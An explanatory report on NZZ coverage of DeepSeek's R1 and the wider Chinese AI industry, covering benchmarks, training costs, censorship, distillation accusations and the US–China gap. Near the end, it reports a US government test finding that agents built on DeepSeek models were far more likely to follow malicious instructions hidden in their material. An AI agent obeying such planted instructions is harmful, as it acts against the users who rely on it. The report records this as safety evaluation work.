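# Ruth Fulterer's NZZ reporting on DeepSeek and China's AI industry

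## Ruth Fulterer, the NZZ and Chinese language models before 2025

Ruth Fulterer is a technology editor at the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), a German-language daily from Zurich. The Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, HSLU (2023), wrote on an event page that Fulterer had been an editor for technology, science and mobility since January 2021 and was known for articles on the IT industry and "most recently in particular on artificial intelligence and ChatGPT", the chatbot that the US company OpenAI launched in late 2022. The NZZ (2026) still listed Fulterer, who signs as "ful.", among the seventeen journalists of its science, technology and mobility desk in its issue of 20 June.

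The NZZ dates from 1780 and carries the subtitle "Schweizerisches Handelsblatt", roughly "Swiss trade journal". Its editorial guidelines describe it as an independent medium in the spirit of classical liberalism, committed to individual and economic freedom. A one-year print subscription costs 998 francs. The NZZ also seeks readers in Germany and Austria, offering them prices in euros, and it lists thirteen correspondents in Berlin and one in Beijing. Eric Gujer has been its editor throughout the period covered here, and Mark Dittli takes over in February 2027. Bueb (2026), in *Mark Dittli wird NZZ‑Chefredakteur*, called Dittli a surprising choice for the paper.

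Web searches found no article by Fulterer on a Chinese AI company, from before 2025 or after, but they may well have missed some. They did not reach the NZZ's English edition or its podcast *Akzent*, and they did not cover Alibaba and Moonshot, two of the main Chinese developers. Anna Weber, who works on the same desk as Fulterer, wrote about the Chinese start-up DeepSeek on 8 February 2025 in *Offene KI an der Weltspitze* ("Open AI at the top of the world") (Weber, 2025). A German computer forum has a copy, without a byline, of an NZZ explainer on R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Neither text is evidence of what Fulterer thought. The NZZ also has correspondents in Beijing, Taipei and San Francisco who might write about Chinese chatbots.

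### How developers build and compare language models

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 50% and about 0.11 for 90%. Training lowers the average error across the training text. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process.

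A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming, and reinforce the steps that lead to correct answers. Writing these steps takes extra computing time for every question, so a reasoning model can be more expensive to run than an ordinary one of the same size. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

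Training cost is the price of the computing used to train a model. It equals the number of chips times the hours they run times the hourly price per chip. A thousand chips running for a thousand hours at two dollars an hour each cost two million dollars. Developers often quote this figure for the final run only, which leaves out earlier failed experiments, staff and the purchase of hardware. Training cost also doesn't directly determine what users pay, because answering questions takes additional computing and a company can sell access at a loss.

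An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though its training data usually stay private. With a closed model, customers send their questions to the developer's computers, and the developer can change the price or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have already copied. Weber saw in DeepSeek's success a conflict between open and closed AI that is more fundamental than the contest between the two powers. Journalists, Weber included, often call open-weight models "open source", but the term overstates how open most of them are, since nobody can rebuild a model from its parameters without its training data.

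Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This is much cheaper than reaching the same ability from scratch. It also makes training costs harder to compare, because the second model's cost does not include what somebody else spent on the first.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare models, such as exam questions with known answers. The score is often the share that a model gets right. Benchmarks allow comparisons that a demonstration on stage does not. But a high score partly reflects memorization if the questions have leaked into the training data. Companies also choose which results to advertise.

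The last term, export controls, refers to US rules that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Neue US-Exportkontrollen und die wichtigsten Fragen für die EU* (Chorzempa and von Daniels, 2023), a paper for a Berlin foreign-policy institute, points out that the rules also cover the machines that make such chips. Otherwise, China could respond to a ban on finished chips by buying the machines and making its own. The controls affect language models because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a developer with fewer or slower chips has to train smaller models, wait longer or find a method that needs less computing power.

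### The Chinese industry up to December 2024

The Chinese government had made AI a national priority well before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from the Berlin China research institute MERICS, mentions the state's 2017 development plan and the companies SenseTime and Megvii, which became household names with computer vision, the automatic analysis of images. Language models were a less visible part of the field. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 26 large Chinese models that could generate coherent text or realistic images and videos, and it stressed how closely government, companies and universities collaborated on them. Chinese developers therefore had experience to build on when ChatGPT appeared, but they lacked a product that the public could use.

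Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, was the first of the big companies to try to compete with ChatGPT. Its founder Robin Li presented the chatbot Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023 to a poor reception. *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the company's market value fell by three billion dollars. For the next five months, people could use Ernie only by invitation.

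The wait had to do with state regulation, since a company in China needs official approval before it offers a chatbot to the general public. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the country's late start to heavy regulatory requirements. Regulators approved the first batch of eight models in August 2023, and Baidu opened Ernie to everyone at the end of that month. According to *China* (2023), a report by the German international broadcaster DW, the start-ups Baichuan and Zhipu AI followed with their own chatbots. DW also reported that the guidelines in place by then required generative AI apps to "adhere to the core values of socialism" and not to threaten national security. ChatGPT was banned in China, so the approved companies did not have to compete with their strongest foreign rival at home.

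In *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure*, Zhang (2023) took the approval of Ernie as a sign that regulators were reasonably confident of its performance, safety settings and "political allegiance". When the news agency AFP asked Ernie about taboo subjects, including the status of Taiwan, the chatbot gave state-approved answers and sometimes none at all, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023).

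Early verdicts on Ernie tended to conflate censorship and ability. In *ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot*, an informal test for the South China Morning Post, Feng found that Ernie dodged certain political questions and that ChatGPT was better on Chinese politics. Ernie did better on recent events because it could supply current information, while ChatGPT's knowledge stopped in 2021. A handful of conversations is too few to rank the two models, but it shows that a chatbot that refuses to talk about Taiwan may still be more useful to someone who wants today's news.

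On 17 October 2023 Li said in Beijing that Baidu's new version, Ernie 4.0, had matched GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and ran it through a series of questions and puzzles on stage. Fortune (2023) reported that Ernie had 45 million users, a quarter of the 180 million estimated for ChatGPT, which had started months earlier. Neither the demonstration nor the user count is strong evidence of quality, because Baidu was presenting its own product and user numbers depend on launch dates and on which services people are allowed to use.

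By then, more companies were entering the field. MERICS later counted 117 approved models, and the large companies involved included Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei. Alibaba, the internet and retail group, developed its own open-source model, Qwen, but also put billions of dollars into at least five of the leading start-ups competing with it. This makes the distinction between "giants" and "start-ups" in much reporting on China less clear than it looks, since Alibaba could well own part of a start-up that overtook Qwen.

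In a study from the first half of 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing picked Ernie Bot 4.0, from the established company Baidu, and GLM-4, from the young company Zhipu, as China's best language models, according to Table.Media's *Who will win the race for the best Chinese language model* (2024). DeepSeek's models were not among those picked.

Observers abroad mostly assumed that China was behind the United States. The headline of Gordon (2023), *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up*, is typical. There were two explanations for the lag, slow approvals and limited access to chips. If slow approvals were the main cause, as MERICS held for the late start, the gap should have narrowed once regulators issued more permits, and the number of approved models did grow from eight to 117. Limited access to chips was harder to fix. If American models kept improving because their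 developers could buy ever more computing power, the export controls should have kept China behind for years, or at least until Chinese factories could supply a substitute.

Beijing acted as if it took the second explanation seriously. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* describes a policy of "independent and controllable" AI at every level of the technology, with the heaviest state support going to semiconductors, the most capital-intensive part. But chip factories take years to build. The weak point in the argument from chips is its assumption that developers need roughly the same amount of computing to reach the same quality. A company that found a way to train a good model with less would escape much of the restriction, and the chip shortage gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to look for one.

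Few people expected that company to be DeepSeek. Hans Uszkoreit, a German specialist in language technology, knew of the firm but told Table.Media in *DeepSeek* (2025) that it "didn't really stand out in this crowd of Chinese model developders". He said this in February 2025, days after R1 had brought it to prominence. Buchmann (2026) reported in *How China is bursting the AI bubble* that by July 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba were saying they had almost caught up with the American suppliers.

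## DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025: quality, cost and first conclusions

DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, less than four weeks after V3, the language model it was built on. A week later DeepSeek's chatbot app was number one in Apple's US download chart, ahead of ChatGPT. That afternoon Gioia da Silva, Philipp Wolf, Leonid Leiva Ariosa and Katrin Büchenbacher answered NZZ readers' questions about DeepSeek in *Ist Deepseek besser als Chat-GPT?* ("Is DeepSeek better than ChatGPT?", 2025). Searches found nothing by Fulterer on R1 from January or February, so this section takes the NZZ's first verdicts from these four journalists and from Weber, whose article followed on 8 February.

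DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is an engineer who became a billionaire as a hedge-fund manager. He began buying thousands of chips from the US company Nvidia in 2021 and founded DeepSeek two years later as a side project. Da Silva and colleagues wrote that R1 matches OpenAI's o1, costs users almost nothing and has open source code, but that it is subject to Chinese law and therefore to Chinese censorship.

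### How good R1 was

The claim that R1 matched o1 rested mostly on DeepSeek's own paper, which came out with the model. Da Silva and colleagues noted that experts dispute how much such tests show and that outsiders still had to check the results. These are some of the scores that DeepSeek reported:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for US school students | 79.8% | 79.2% |
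| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems of mixed difficulty | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (share of human entrants beaten) | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The explainer's wording, "similar or slightly better" in mathematics and programming, is a little generous. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a lead of 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's publications because its researchers had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China, so the two columns come from different testers. The explainer also passed on users' impressions that R1 invents facts less often than other chatbots. The last row, where R1 answered far fewer factual questions correctly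 than o1, doesn't support that impression. It doesn't settle how often R1 makes things up either, because wrong answers and refusals both lower the score.

R1 became strong in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, a method typical of reasoning models. Helmholtz's *DeepSeek Has Upped the Pace* (2025), an interview with researchers at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, traces the method to a paper DeepSeek published in February 2024, almost a year before the stock market reacted.

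DeepSeek's researchers first applied the method directly to V3, without showing it any solutions written by people. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, 16 in the published set-up. A simple program rewarded each answer that ended in the correct result and kept to the required format. The training software then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive weights more probable and the tokens in answers with negative weights less probable. If all 16 answers are right, or all are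 wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Older methods usually trained a second model to judge the first. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that model, which saves computation.

During training, this trial version, R1-Zero, improved its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps without being shown examples of this. But the solutions were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the researchers therefore first trained the model on a few thousand readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning, trained it on about 800,000 further examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

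The reliance on automatic checking would explain why R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming but fell behind on general facts, which a model has to learn from its training text.

### What the training cost

The figure that made R1 famous, 5.6 million dollars, is for training V3. In their technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek's researchers counted 2.664 million chip hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final adjustments. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to 5.576 million dollars. The researchers also stated there that this sum leaves out earlier research and experiments. Many accounts attached the figure to R1. *It Wasn’t Me*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, gives 5.6 million dollars as DeepSeek's claim about R1 and names that claim as the apparent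 trigger for the stock market panic.

DeepSeek did not publish a training cost for R1 until September 2025, when a version of its paper appeared in the journal *Nature*. Turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip hours, or 294,000 dollars at the same two dollars an hour. Including the training of V3, the total comes to about 2.94 million chip hours, or about 5.87 million dollars.

Both figures have the usual omissions, including the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. At an assumed 30,000 dollars each, they would cost about 61 million dollars, eleven times the rental figure of 5.6 million, not counting buildings or electricity. Developers like to quote the rental price because the owner can use the chips again for the next model, but a start-up with only 5.6 million dollars could not have done what DeepSeek did.

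Some Americans doubted the hours themselves. Fortune (2025) quoted Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, who did not believe that DeepSeek had managed with the reduced-capacity H800. A rough calculation shows that the hours are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token, because its network is divided into many parts and activates only a few at a time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter and token, which makes some 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. To finish in 2.664 million chip hours, each chip would have to carry out about 340 trillion operations a second, around a third of the H800's rated maximum at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek's engineers did much of the work at 8-bit precision, at which the chip is rated twice as fast.

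Alexandr Wang, then head of the US data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 H100s, a more powerful Nvidia chip, and could not admit it because of the export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously". Neither offered evidence. Even if Wang was right, the cost given for V3 could still be correct, since it covers one training run and not everything the company owns. But a large hidden stock of chips would mean that the experiments before that run cost much more than outsiders assumed.

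Da Silva and colleagues were careful to attribute the claim of efficiency to DeepSeek's "own statements". They explained the efficiency by the training algorithms, lower precision and better use of the available computers. They also reported that DeepSeek charged five percent of OpenAI's price. The list prices for developers support this. At launch, a million tokens of output cost 2.19 dollars from R1 and 60 dollars from o1, which puts R1's price at a little under four percent of o1's.

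### Censorship and data protection

The NZZ's journalists tried the chatbot. It handled non-political requests without trouble, including one for a presentation about Swiss Easter eggs. When they asked what had happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, it began to write about the Tiananmen massacre, then deleted the text after a few seconds and proposed a different subject. The same happened with questions about Taiwan, the Uyghurs, Xi Jinping and the Covid protests of 2022. Da Silva and colleagues concluded that a separate program probably checks finished answers. They cited a report by the technology site Ars Technica that the censorship occurs only online and that users can avoid it by running the model themselves.

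The first conclusion fits what they saw, but the second was too optimistic. In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. The company would have had little reason to do so if the downloaded model had answered them freely. DeepSeek had applied its filter to a model whose training had already shaped what it wrote about politics.

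Censorship also affects how a chatbot performs on ordinary news. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, cited a test by NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sources. DeepSeek's chatbot repeated false claims in 30% of cases, compared with an average of 40% for ten leading chatbots. It was still less useful than its rivals because it gave no useful answer in 53% of cases, compared with an average of 22%.

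The explainer said plainly that users had to let DeepSeek collect their interests, their device's exact location and even the speed and rhythm of their typing, and pass personal data to third parties. It added that nobody can rule out the Chinese government forcing a company to hand over data. Italy blocked the app on 30 January, and Belgium and Ireland opened investigations, according to *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence after DeepSeek* (2025), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

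Da Silva and colleagues recommended downloading the model to avoid this, since no data should then leave the computer. Peter Fintl of the consultancy Capgemini told them that hundreds of developers were checking whether that was true. But at one byte per parameter, R1 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory, which only companies and universities are likely to have. The versions that run on a laptop are much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. An individual who wanted privacy could therefore run a weaker model at home or trust another company to run the full one.

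The reports differed on what DeepSeek had disclosed. According to the explainer, DeepSeek had released its source code but kept the training data secret. Two weeks later, Weber wrote that it had released the trained model and a detailed paper, but neither the data nor the code that controlled the training. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was leading an attempt to rebuild R1 with data and code that everyone can inspect. He told Weber that data are the "secret recipe" that gives companies their advantage. Weber also reported that in a first test by the security company Enkrypt AI, DeepSeek's chatbot produced much more toxic and harmful content than ChatGPT. DeepSeek cannot correct copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

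### The distillation accusation

OpenAI soon accused DeepSeek of having caught up by training on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using those answers to build a competitor. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). The most concrete public claim was that somebody had extracted large amounts of ChatGPT data through a developer account in late 2024. *7 questions you have about DeepSeek (and the answers)* (Buchmann, 2025), published in a Swiss online retailer's magazine, repeated this claim. Such a download would show an opportunity for distillation, but to show that it took place, OpenAI would also have to establish who was behind the account and what they did with the data.

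Users had noticed in December that V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of deliberate copying than it sounds, because by 2024 the web was full of text ChatGPT had written, and any model trained on the web would have absorbed some of it. DeepSeek's researchers gave that explanation in the *Nature* paper, where they denied copying OpenAI's outputs on purpose but conceded that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

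According to Princeton CITP, the accusation was that DeepSeek had collected a massive number of answers from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, but OpenAI showed users only summaries of its reasoning. Copied answers could have improved V3's style and general knowledge, but they are a poor explanation for R1-Zero's jump in mathematics, which came from using a program to check results.

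Distillation is effective, as DeepSeek's own paper shows in a direct comparison on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while training on R1's answers brought it to 72.6%. If DeepSeek trained V3 on OpenAI's answers in the same way, OpenAI paid part of V3's real cost. The public evidence from early 2025 is consistent with this but does not prove it. OpenAI was also poorly placed to complain because, as Weber pointed out, developers mostly gather their training data from the internet without asking the authors, some of whom have sued.

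### Nvidia's fall and what people read into it

On Monday, 27 January, Nvidia lost 589 billion dollars in market value, or 17%. Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* records this as the largest one-day loss of any company in history. The value fell because DeepSeek's efficiency had put in question the need to spend vast sums on Nvidia's latest chips, as Rai and Purnell (2025) reported in *What is China’s DeepSeek*.

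The fall may not have been a judgment on the technology, because DeepSeek had published the cost of V3 a month earlier and R1 a week earlier. Only the app's place in the download charts was new that Monday. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella immediately objected to the investors' reasoning, arguing that if AI gets cheaper, people will use more of it, and total demand for chips may rise. Nvidia's shares recovered almost 9% the next day.

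Da Silva and colleagues thought OpenAI was under pressure because its lead was not safe in the long run and investors might ask why they should put billions more into it. They added that data protection still favoured OpenAI. That advantage was smaller than it seemed, because anyone could run R1 outside China. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered the model to its own cloud customers on 29 January. According to a later Bruegel policy brief, large models become a riskier investment when prices fall and competitors can extract knowledge from them, and governments have to choose between protecting investors and encouraging the copying that makes AI cheaper. Tunstall expected less upheaval. He told Weber that open and closed models would coexist because each suits different uses, as with other software.

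Early commentators disagreed about the export controls. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that R1 called into question the advantage in computing power that the controls were supposed to protect. The EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) also saw doubts about whether the American strategy worked. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) said it was too early to speak of failure.

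Da Silva and colleagues gave both readings. They wrote that the controls had reached their goal in one sense, since DeepSeek had to make do with chips "only half as powerful", but they ended with the view of "numerous experts" that sanctions merely made Chinese companies more innovative and efficient. The word "merely" goes too far. The H800 performs the calculations used in AI training about as fast as the H100. To comply with the rules of October 2022, Nvidia had cut the speed at which chips exchange data to somewhat less than half. DeepSeek's engineers put much effort into working around the slow connections, so the claim about innovation is partly right. Yet Nvidia could sell the H800 to China legally until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. V3 and R1 therefore show that the first version of the controls had a large gap, but not whether the stricter version would hold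 back later models. Liang himself described the controls as an obstacle, telling the Chinese magazine *Waves* in July 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

The investor Marc Andreessen made the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, when he posted "DeepSeek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January (Booth and Milmo, 2025, *Into the deep*). Zakaria went further in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, calling the episode in some ways "a much bigger deal". Few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek is a private company that competed with American firms in their own field.

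*What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that R1 was not a turning point. The order of events supports this view. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before the United States did, whereas R1 only matched a model that OpenAI had first shown in September 2024. By December, OpenAI had already announced a successor, o3, which scored 96.7% on AIME 2024 against R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek had not overtaken OpenAI, but it had narrowed the gap to a few months and made the result cheap and available to all, which was remarkable.

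Malik thought the analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) similarly argued that the shock must have come from DeepSeek's nationality, because almost nobody cared when American researchers built an open reasoning model of similar performance for less than 50 dollars. Ifri's description fits s1, a model from early 2025 by researchers at Stanford and other institutions. The cost comparison is unfair to DeepSeek, because the s1 researchers took a finished Qwen model from Alibaba and trained it for 26 minutes on 1,000 problems, with solutions distilled from a Google model. The 50 dollars covered about seven chip hours but not what Alibaba and Google had spent on developing their models.

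## Baidu, Alibaba, Moonshot and the race with Western labs, March 2025 to December 2026

There are no articles by Fulterer to draw on for this period, so its two main conclusions come from other people. The first is from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who told DW in October 2025 that "China is now moving at the same speed as the US". The second is that good models that anyone can download undermine Western labs' business. Buchmann put this most bluntly in July 2026, in the title *How China is bursting the AI bubble*.

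### Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek after R1

On 16 March 2025 Baidu released Ernie 4.5 and its first reasoning model, Ernie X1. Baidu claimed that X1 was as good as DeepSeek's R1 at half the price, and that Ernie 4.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks for about 1% of the price. The second comparison flattered Baidu because GPT-4.5 was unusually expensive. OpenAI decided a month later to withdraw it from its developer service. Ernie 4.5 cost about 22% as much as GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model.

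Baidu's reversal on open models was more surprising than its prices. Its founder, Robin Li, had said in April 2024 that open models would fall further and further behind closed ones. In February 2025 he told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much publishing a strong model increases its adoption, and on 30 June Baidu published the weights of ten versions of Ernie 4.5, the largest with 424 billion parameters. Baidu reported that one of them beat DeepSeek's V3 on 22 of 28 benchmarks, though V3 was by then six months old. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, according to Hugging Face's series of articles ending with *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). But Baidu kept its next big model, Ernie 5.0, closed when it presented it in November 2025.

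Alibaba also released both open and closed models. In April 2025 it published the weights of eight Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The smallest ran on a phone, and the largest needed a server. Users could switch the written-out reasoning on for hard questions and off for easy ones to save money. In September Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, which had more than a trillion parameters, but kept its weights private. The common contrast between open Chinese and closed American models is therefore too simple, although it holds for most of the models that people outside China used.

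DeepSeek never released the R2 that many people expected, but improved its existing models instead. In May 2025 it updated R1. On AIME 2025, a new set of problems from the math competition that R1 had become known for solving, the model's score rose from 70.0% to 87.5%. OpenAI's o3, released six weeks earlier, scored 88.9%. The updated R1 generated about 23,000 tokens per problem, compared with 12,000 before, so part of the improvement came from using almost twice as much computing per answer.

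DeepSeek's researchers wrote in their December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 that the gap between closed and open models seemed to be widening. They also wrote that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less computing power. This was unusually frank, since they had good reason to claim the opposite. Two months earlier, Domingos had told DW that the Chinese were at the frontier and trying to pull ahead.

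More releases followed in the spring. In *Eight Days in China*, White, who visited laboratories in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in late April 2026, counted five major open model releases in little more than a week. DeepSeek published V4 on 24 April. Il Sole 24 Ore's *DeepSeek and others* interpreted it as the company's attempt to shed its reputation for "low-cost reasoning" and offer a more comprehensive frontier model.

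### Moonshot's K2 and the 4.6 million dollars

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, published Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The Swiss online retailer Digitec reported in its magazine that K2 scored 53.7% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, ahead of DeepSeek's V3 with 46.9% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with 44.7%, but warned that all the figures came from Moonshot. The comparison was fair in that none of the three was a reasoning model, but it favoured K2 by omitting OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was stronger and had been available for three months.

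Moonshot filled that gap on 6 November with K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that could make 200 to 300 calls to tools such as a search engine without human help. Moonshot reported that, with tools allowed, K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 41.7%. GPT-5 stayed ahead on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, with 74.9% to 71.3%.

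The US broadcaster CNBC, citing a single unnamed source, reported that K2 Thinking had cost 4.6 million dollars to train. A few days later, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in a Reddit Q&A that the number was not official and that training costs were hard to quantify because so much of the money goes into research and experiments.

A rough calculation suggests that 4.6 million dollars is a believable price for the main training of K2, but it leaves nothing for turning K2 into a reasoning model. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that takes about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, nine-tenths of what V3 needed. If Moonshot's chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's and also cost two dollars an hour, the run would have cost about 4.8 million dollars.

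It may also leave out costs that others paid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accusation was more specific than OpenAI's a year earlier, but the evidence still came from a competitor. The exchanges could have improved Moonshot's later models, though Anthropic's figures don't show by how much.

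### How close China has come

Kimi K3, which Moonshot presented on 16 July 2026, is the best evidence for the view that China is catching up. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, can process images and accepts up to a million tokens at once. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), K3 ranked first on the comparison platform Arena in front-end coding, which means programming the part of a website that users see. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Arena's general ranking for text, K3 tied with Sol and beat the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks before.

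Arena shows a user two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which is better. It calculates ratings from many such votes, much as chess federations do from games. If one model leads another by *d* points, it should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their direct comparisons. A lead of 20 points corresponds to winning 53% of the time, and a tie means that users had no clear preference. Because Moonshot could not choose the questions, these ratings are better evidence than the scores for K2. But people vote on what they can judge at a glance, and they are much more likely to notice an ugly website than a subtle mistake in a long piece of research.

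K3 ranked slightly lower on benchmarks with fixed answers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the US education company DeepLearning.AI, placed it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on many of them. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models still lagged behind the American leaders across the full range of abilities. Even the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) claimed only that K3 was "close to" the leading closed models.

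Measuring the gap in time is more useful. The US research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one scale, then checks how much earlier an American model reached the score of the best Chinese one. In *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023*, from January 2026, it found that the delay had varied between 4 and 14 months. After K3 appeared, DW also put the gap at a few months. A steady delay of seven months means that China is moving at the same speed as the United States, as Domingos said, but not catching up. K3's delay seems to be at or below the short end of Epoch AI's range, but the gap is always smallest on the day a Chinese company releases a new model.

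The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was harsher. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material than agents running on the American models tested. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which wants American models to win, but it published its results in enough detail for others to check. Good mathematics scores don't guarantee that a model is safe to use, and few of the enthusiastic reports about K2 or K3 tested for safety.

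By December 2026 the American companies had again released newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index benchmark at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed about 21%. K3's rank in July is therefore a poor guide to its current standing, and rankings can't cover models that a company uses only internally.

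### The shortage of chips

One argument against China catching up is that better models still require more computing power and data. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* holds that DeepSeek only seemed to have escaped this rule, and that American models continued to improve substantially by following it. DeepSeek's remarks on V3.2 support this, as does Moonshot's K3, which is almost three times the size of K2. Chinese engineers have found ways to get the same results with less computing power, but they still want as much of it as they can get.

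Chinese AI companies have much less computing power than their Western rivals. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones need more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, and Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips abroad, so 7% doesn't describe the whole gap. Still, it suggests that a Chinese company would struggle to match the largest American training runs using data centers in China.

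Huawei has made more progress with running finished models than with training new ones. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed and gone back to Nvidia's. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training is harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly and one faulty chip can stop them all, while each chatbot answer needs only a few chips. If Huawei's chips take over answering users, DeepSeek can keep its Nvidia chips for training.

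The shortage also helps explain why Chinese companies publish their weights. The analyst Chan told Scientific American that the laboratories talk about their limited computing "all the time". If they publish a model, foreign companies can run it in their own data centres, and the developer reaches customers it could not have served itself, although the foreign companies collect most of the fees. In July 2026, demand for Moonshot's K3 came so close to the company's capacity that it had to stop accepting new subscriptions for a while.

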